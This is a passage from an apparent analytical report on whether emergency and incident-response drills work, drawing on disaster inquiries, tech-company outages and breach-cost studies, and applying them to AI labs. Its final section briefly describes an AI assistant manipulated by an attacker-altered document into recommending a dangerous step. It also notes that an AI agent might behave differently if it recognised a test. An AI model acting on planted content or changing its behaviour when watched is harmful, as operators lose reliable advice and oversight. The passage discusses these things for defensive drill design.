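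The plants' safety record doesn't prove that the drills work either. It mostly reflects how rarely serious reactor accidents happen, while the drills are meant to limit the harm once one does.

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some disaster plans fail because they are "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events that nobody has enough experience to plan for, such as the evacuation of a crowded region after a nuclear accident. Their maps, timetables and lists of equipment make the danger look manageable. According to Clarke, they serve mainly to persuade regulators and the public that experts are in control, so that a risky activity can go ahead.

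In Clarke's account, planners often start from something familiar and argue that an unfamiliar disaster would be similar. For example, they might treat an evacuation from radiation like an evacuation from a hurricane, although people may be much more frightened of radiation and many who were told to stay may flee. Clarke doesn't claim that the planners are usually lying, and once the plan exists, they may come to believe it themselves.

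One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. In its plan, the oil industry promised to have equipment at the scene within about five hours. But the barge meant to carry it was out of service for repairs, and help took more than twelve hours to arrive.

Parts of the Pam plan fit Clarke's description well. Its search and rescue chapter said that the federal transport function "will provide transportation of rescued victims", so a reader would assume that buses were available. The 2011 flu strategy also fits to some extent, since it assumed that another pandemic would be enough like flu for the strategy to work.

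But his argument works less well for the people who took part in these exercises. They weren't reassuring anyone, since the Pam planners said openly that their transport plan was barely started, and the Cygnus report said that the UK wasn't ready. Both exercises exposed the weakness, but people with money and authority then failed to act.

This is also the best reply to Clarke. A plan can go on listing 600 buses if nobody asks to see them, but an exercise can require a named official to produce the contract, or ten of the buses with drivers by noon. At the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, another of Clarke's cases, a 1986 exercise led a licensing board to find fundamental flaws in the emergency plan. The county and state had thought a safe evacuation impossible and refused to take part, so the power company had planned to use its own employees. The NRC eventually licensed the plant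 after a second exercise, but it closed without ever operating commercially.

But an exercise can also become part of the fantasy. If the scenario is easy and the organisers announce a success, the plan looks even more trustworthy. In *Disasters, lessons learned, and fantasy documents* (2009), the political scientist Thomas Birkland extended Clarke's idea to the reports people write after disasters. An organisation can publish a list of "lessons learned" to show that it has responded, even if nobody has learned or changed anything.

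### Publishing the findings and checking the repairs

To make exercises harder to ignore, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and for governments to publish reports on all civil emergency exercises unless national security prevents it. Findings should come out within three months and a plan of specific fixes within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The Inquiry also wants a single online archive, which would have given councils the Cygnus report, and an independent statutory body for preparedness.

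The first large test of this advice is going slowly. The UK's Exercise Pegasus rehearsed the early stages of a pandemic on three days in September and October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The scenario used an imaginary enterovirus rather than flu, which is an improvement. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026. The government used early findings in its new *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, but said it would not publish the full report until winter 2026. Under the Inquiry's timetable, findings from the first three phases would have been due by the end of January 2026.

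Publishing the findings of each phase separately would be better, because a hospital or council might otherwise wait more than a year to read about a fault that officials discovered on the first day. The government can reasonably say that it wanted to finish the exercise before publishing.

Publication also has drawbacks. If officials expect press coverage of the results, they may choose an easier scenario, and participants may be less willing to admit mistakes. An independent body could reduce the first problem by choosing the scenario itself. Getting participants to admit mistakes is harder, but the NRC's approach of penalising missed mistakes more than admitted ones seems promising.

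Someone also has to check the repairs. After the Manchester bombing, Sir John Saunders held public hearings to take evidence on progress with his recommendations, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendation hearings*. Public hearings make it much harder for an organisation to drop a repair unnoticed, though officials can still describe a repair that doesn't work. For something like the New Orleans buses, an inspector would do better to phone a few drivers from the list without warning and ask where they would collect their bus.

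## Do drills help with outages and breaches, and does the evidence carry over to AI labs?

An AI lab depends on the same kinds of data centres, login systems and keys as any large technology company, so evidence from computing should apply to it more directly than evidence from births or floods. But the computing evidence is weaker. Engineers at Facebook, Google and Netflix have described real failures that they think they handled better because they had practised, but they had no unpractised team for comparison. IBM and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan do compare companies that rehearse with companies that don't, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

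### Facebook's restart in October 2021

Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021, according to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022), a talk by a Meta employee. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), published the next day, traced the outage to routine maintenance. A command meant to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins Facebook's data centres, disconnected all the data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

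A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites send the rest of the internet the routes to its servers. A site stops doing this if it loses contact with the data centres, since that usually means the site itself is faulty. This time every site lost contact at once, so nobody could reach Facebook's address servers, although they were still running. The engineers had also lost their normal network, their backup network and many of the tools they use to investigate outages. They had to go to the data centres in person, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

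For years Facebook had run "storm" drills, in which engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone. The company credits these drills with giving its staff the experience to bring the load back gradually after the outage, without another systemwide failure. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems or crashed the services again.

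Facebook's claim that its drills helped with the restart is fairly believable, because staff had practised the same specific task that the restart required. But Facebook was judging its own drills a day after an embarrassing failure, and nobody knows how an unpractised team would have done. The drills don't seem to have helped staff get into the buildings.

That last problem should worry AI labs, because a lab that guards its model weights well will also have doors and permissions that slow down its own engineers. A lab could rehearse for this problem by having the on-call team reach a locked-down server while the normal network and login system are unavailable. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, revised its emergency access procedures after two global outages in late 2025, according to its *Code Orange* (2026).

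### Breaking things on purpose

Google has run company-wide failure tests, called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Engineers break live systems over several days, and the organisers keep key experts and managers from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's own account of the programme, is unusually frank about what went wrong.

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the call could hold only 40. During another call, someone put the line on hold, and the hold music played to everyone else. In a simulated power cut, data centre staff needed to buy a lot of diesel for the generators. They couldn't find the procedure for emergency spending, so they turned to a colleague who was willing to put a six-figure sum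 on his own credit card.

A simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters exposed hidden dependencies. Some teams moved their services from the failed data centre to their own workstations, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. The outage also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. An approvals system switched over to another site but was useless, because all the approvers, and everyone who could appoint new ones, were in the earthquake zone.

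These are good examples of the first two steps from a drill to a better response, because the drills found faults and Google fixed several of them before the next test. The medical trials barely measured whether drills exposed faults or led to fixes. Google's tests also take up the time of hundreds of engineers and operations staff, and they have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue.

Evidence from real emergencies is thinner. Kripa Krishnan, a manager at Google, told Network Computing that the company's technical systems came through Hurricane Sandy in 2012 without trouble. But people had flooded homes, no power or no way to find the phone numbers they needed, and their worried messages overwhelmed the incident managers. In a later drill, Google bombarded its incident managers with similar messages. The earlier drills may have helped the systems survive the storm, but good engineering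 in general may also explain it.

Netflix tests smaller failures much more often. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down production servers at random, so engineers have to build services that keep working when they lose one. In *A State of Xen* (2014), Netflix described a weekend when Amazon, whose cloud it uses, restarted many machines for an urgent security fix. The restarts hit 218 of Netflix's roughly 2,700 database servers, and 22 didn't restart successfully. Software replaced them automatically, and Netflix reported no downtime. The company also practises losing a whole region of Amazon's cloud. In *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015), it credited this practice with keeping the disruption brief when an Amazon database service failed that September.

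But Chaos Monkey was already in use on Christmas Eve 2012, when a fault in the Amazon service that distributes traffic between servers cut off many Netflix customers for hours. Netflix had rehearsed losing servers, but this fault disrupted a service that all its servers in the region relied on. Like the airline pilots in the simulator, companies seem to do best in emergencies that resemble their practice.

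Companies also choose which stories to publish, and stories about successful drills make them look good. Chaos Monkey mostly tests software, so it offers no evidence that a drill in which lawyers and executives meet will improve how they handle a theft.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since gone further and now cuts the power to entire production regions, including ones that run AI workloads, as its engineers explain in *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026). They started with regions not yet in use and copies of production regions, then moved to the smallest real region and finally to large ones. This is probably the largest live exercise any AI developer has described, though it rehearses a power cut, not a theft or a misbehaving model. The gradual approach would suit a lab that wants to test an emergency stop on its training clusters.

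Engineers sometimes credit their recovery tools more than their drills. In an account from @Scale (2026), an engineering conference series, a team wrote that a recent incident would have been "substantially worse" if it hadn't built and tested its recovery tools beforehand. The team also requires regular drills so that engineers are comfortable using those tools under stress.

### Do tested plans make breaches cheaper?

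People who claim that drills save money often cite IBM's yearly study of data breaches, done with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In the 2023 edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, breaches cost an average of $3.62 million at organisations that did a lot of response planning and testing, and $5.11 million at those that did little or none. IBM describes the $1.49 million difference as 34%, but it is 29% of the higher figure.

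That number is now three years old. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) lists 30 factors that raise or lower costs. Response planning and testing isn't among them, although IBM still recommends regular tests. According to the headline findings of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the average breach cost a record $4.99 million, and extensive use of AI and automation in security saved $1.93 million. Those findings include no figure for testing plans.

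One item on the 2025 list is a good reason to distrust all of these savings. Organisations with "quantum security tools" had breaches that cost $196,951 less than average, a larger apparent saving than for employee training ($192,266) or software that detects intruders on laptops and servers ($168,361). Quantum security tools mainly protect against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. No such computer existed when the breaches happened, so the tools can't have saved money by stopping an attack from one. A few may have helped indirectly, for example by making companies check where they use encryption. More likely, the breaches cost less because companies that buy these tools have large budgets and capable security teams. IBM's method could easily overstate the savings from drills in the same way.

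Some of IBM's other results change a lot from year to year. In 2023, victims of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) had costs $470,000 lower if they called the police. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) put the saving at nearly $1 million. In 2025, IBM found no such benefit. The police may have become less useful, or the study may be too noisy to measure the effect.

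IBM didn't choose its 600 or so organisations at random, so it warns readers not to calculate margins of error. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and it says it left out variables that might explain the results. People at each organisation estimated part of the costs. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether drills prevent breaches.

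Most breaches also cost far less than the average. DeepStrike (2026), a security company, cites a Verizon study of about 38,000 paid insurance claims in the US, in which the median breach cost about $83,000. Insurance doesn't cover every loss, so the true median is probably higher. Still, a company can't save $1.49 million on a typical breach if the breach costs far less than that.

IBM has a commercial interest in drills. Its 2024 report recommends crisis simulations and links to IBM's own simulation centre. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) also recommends regular tabletop exercises, and mentions in the same paragraph that the firm runs them for clients. People who sell drills have little reason to look for evidence against them, though that doesn't make their advice wrong.

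### Insurance claims

Marsh McLennan has better data, because its analysts compared thousands of organisations' answers to its security questionnaire with their insurance claims histories, according to Computer Weekly. It found that organisations that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event, CIR Magazine reports in *Tabletop drills cut cyber event likelihood by 13%*.

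The 13% reduction is relative, so the absolute reduction is smaller. If 10% of companies that don't drill have a material event each year, 8.7% of those that drill would have one. That is one fewer event a year for every 77 companies that drill.

The result is also strange, as Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) acknowledges, because response plans are mostly for use after an intruder gets in. Drills could still reduce claims. A team that throws an intruder out within an hour may have nothing to claim for, and an exercise may reveal a weakness that the company then fixes. But good management could produce the same result. Suppose half of all companies are well run and have an 8% chance of a material event, while the other half have a 13% chance. If 60% of the well-run companies drill and 30% of the others do, the companies that drill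 will have about 14% fewer events per company than those that don't, even if the drills have no effect.

Marsh's own findings make this explanation more likely. By 2025, companies differed in how well they had put their security measures into practice rather than in whether they had them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). A company that holds regular drills probably also installs its software updates on time. Companies also use the questionnaire to prepare to buy insurance, so they have a reason to give flattering answers. Marsh earns money both from advising on cyber risk and from arranging insurance against it.

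### A trial of phishing training

Employee training does well in both analyses. In 2023 IBM credited it with almost exactly the same saving as testing a response plan, and Marsh ranked awareness training third, one place above response planning. Researchers have since tested one common kind of training more rigorously and found that it had very little effect.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system. They sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months. Employees who clicked the link in an email saw either an error page or one of several kinds of training. The trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Employees who had recently taken the yearly security course did no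 better than those who had taken it long before.

In about three quarters of cases, employees spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The IBM and Marsh comparisons have the same problem, but this study also had randomly assigned groups, which showed how small the real effect was.

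A drill probably has advantages over a web page, because participants can't close it after ten seconds, they practise a task instead of reading about one, and colleagues are watching. The trial therefore isn't direct evidence against drills, but it should make a lab wary of assuming that training works because everybody has completed it, and of claims based on comparing companies that train with companies that don't.

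Reviews of cyber exercises don't fill the gap. Angafor, Yevseyeva and He (2020), in *Game-Based Learning*, reviewed tabletop exercises for incident response and favoured them, mainly for the skills and teamwork they can build. *A Systematic Review of Current Cybersecurity Training Methods* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) covers 142 studies of training for ordinary computer users, not incident teams.

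No controlled trial appears to have tested whether incident response drills improve how companies handle real breaches. An insurer could run one by offering free drills to a random half of its clients, but it would need about 7,900 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8.7% in one year. A trial that measured how fast companies contain intruders might need fewer.

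### Can practice make a complex system reliable?

With so little direct evidence, the case for drills at AI labs depends partly on a broader argument about organisations that do dangerous work. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley began to study why some of these organisations have so few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes US aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, crowded deck, often at night. Crews train constantly, several people check each important step, and even the most junior sailor on deck can suspend flight operations without asking a superior. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which recommends treating small errors as warnings, practising recovery and letting the person who knows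 most decide, whatever their rank.

Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their staff are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but that they must also follow central orders exactly when a failure spreads fast. He doubted that an organisation could manage both.

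The carrier research partly answers this, because crews seemed to follow strict procedures in routine work but defer to whoever had the most expertise when the pace picked up. However, the researchers chose these organisations because they were unusually safe, so the studies wouldn't show whether less reliable organisations had trained just as hard.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons, which had a very good safety record. He found many near-disasters, including some that the safety measures had caused. On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan also argued that organisations learn poorly from close calls, because people hide mistakes to protect themselves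 and secrecy keeps the lessons from spreading.

Facebook's outage fits both theories fairly well. A maintenance command, a bug and a safety feature combined in a way nobody had planned for, as Perrow would expect, but practice still helped the engineers recover. The disagreement is mostly about whether organisations can prevent accidents, whereas drills mostly prepare people to respond after one happens. If Perrow is right, a lab has more reason to practise recovery, but it shouldn't treat good drill scores as a sign that its systems are safe.

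His theory also suggests making the system more forgiving as an alternative to practice. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. A lab can get a similar effect by limiting how fast anyone can copy the model weights, and it should choose that limit over another drill if it can't do both.

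### Staff turnover, change and rare events

Aircraft carriers have high staff turnover, as AI labs do. Officers often leave after two or three years, and many of the sailors are very young. The Navy copes by training constantly. Turnover at labs therefore doesn't weaken the case for drills, but it does mean that new staff should take real roles in them. Labs do have one disadvantage, which is that a new sailor learns an established job from an experienced petty officer, while jobs at a lab may change as often as the people doing them.

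The pace of change at AI labs is a more serious problem. It weakens the case for rehearsing detailed steps, since a procedure practiced in January may no longer exist in June. It matters less for skills that outlast a particular system, such as reaching the person who can stop a run, checking that a key no longer works, or restarting services gradually. Facebook's engineers could apply what they had learned from regional failures to a global one because the restart was similar.

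Carrier crews also land aircraft every day at sea, so they get constant feedback. A lab may deal with leaked keys fairly often, but the theft of a leading model's weights would be rare. The case for practising is stronger for rare events, because people can't learn from experience they don't have, but it is also much harder to find out whether the practice works. If labs respond well to half of their serious incidents, and drills would raise this to 70%, researchers would need about 93 incidents at labs that drill and 93 at labs that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If five labs had four serious incidents a year each, that would take more than nine years.

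By then the incidents would be quite different, so labs will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether teams can handle new scenarios and whether old faults stay fixed. They can also treat small incidents as partial tests. Even a leaked marketing key shows how quickly staff find its owner and whether cancelling it works.

### Inspection, secrecy and opponents

La Porte and his colleagues thought outside scrutiny helped keep these organisations reliable. Inspectors watch nuclear plants' exercises and check the fixes, but nobody does this at AI labs. This weakens the case for drills more than any difference in technology does, because the drills that failed in New Orleans and at the Manchester police had no follow-up. A lab can partly make up for the lack of inspectors by inviting an outside observer who later returns to test the fixes. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted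 ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among their security priorities. Several of the people behind that study work for a company that sells such assessments. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

Secrecy makes labs slower to learn from one another. Each has few serious incidents of its own to learn from and may see the others as rivals. Airlines compete too, but since 1976 US pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which shares the lessons. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better sharing of incidents second in importance. Until labs routinely share incidents, they could at least exchange drill scenarios with system names removed.

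Secrecy inside a lab can also spoil a drill. Many employees shouldn't know how the lab protects its weights, and some of them may be responders. If the organisers give everyone extra access for the drill, they will miss the delays a real theft would involve. Responders should start with their normal permissions and have to request any further access they need.

Labs also face attackers who can learn how they respond and plan around it, whereas the emergencies midwives practise for, such as a baby's stuck shoulder, don't adapt to training. Gekker and colleagues warn that some of these attackers are states, which no single company can handle. Any benefit from drills may therefore fade against skilled attackers, even if staff remember everything. This is a reason to use a live red team in some drills, so that somebody is trying to defeat the response, and to hide the playbooks from anyone who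 doesn't need them.

### Fast attacks and AI responders

Drills help only if responders have time to act. A well-drilled team could have saved much of the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop the first run in July 2026. Drills probably wouldn't help against an attack that finishes in five minutes, because nobody would have started responding by then. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, expect advanced AI to shorten the time available for responding to attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. IBM (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary companies.

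For the fastest attacks, the lab needs software that cuts access without waiting for a person. Drills can still test that software, and executives can decide beforehand how much disruption from false alarms they will accept.

Organisations still took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to Baker Donelson's account of IBM's 2026 study. In the 2025 study, about three quarters of the time to identify and contain a breach passed before the organisation identified it, so a drill that begins with an alarm rehearses only the last quarter.

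Responders are getting faster too. Half of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study use AI agents to hunt for threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). At an AI lab, agents may soon do most of the early work in an incident, such as searching logs and proposing which accounts to lock. That would weaken the case for training people to do those tasks quickly, but make their judgement more important. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical power-grid operator whose AI assistant has read a document that an attacker altered. The assistant recommends a dangerous step that looks like normal procedure, and the tired operator accepts it.

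A lab could include this in a functional exercise by having the assistant recommend, with plausible evidence, that the team restore an account the thief controls. The team passes if someone checks the recommendation against logs the assistant can't edit.

Labs can also run much better experiments on AI responders than on people. A lab can run an agent through the same simulated theft 1,000 times, change one line of the playbook in a random subset of runs, and measure the difference within a day, which no hospital could do with its midwives. But the results would apply only to that agent, and it might behave differently if it recognised the simulation. They also wouldn't show how well people cope when the agent fails or is under suspicion, so the lab should run some drills with its AI assistants switched off.
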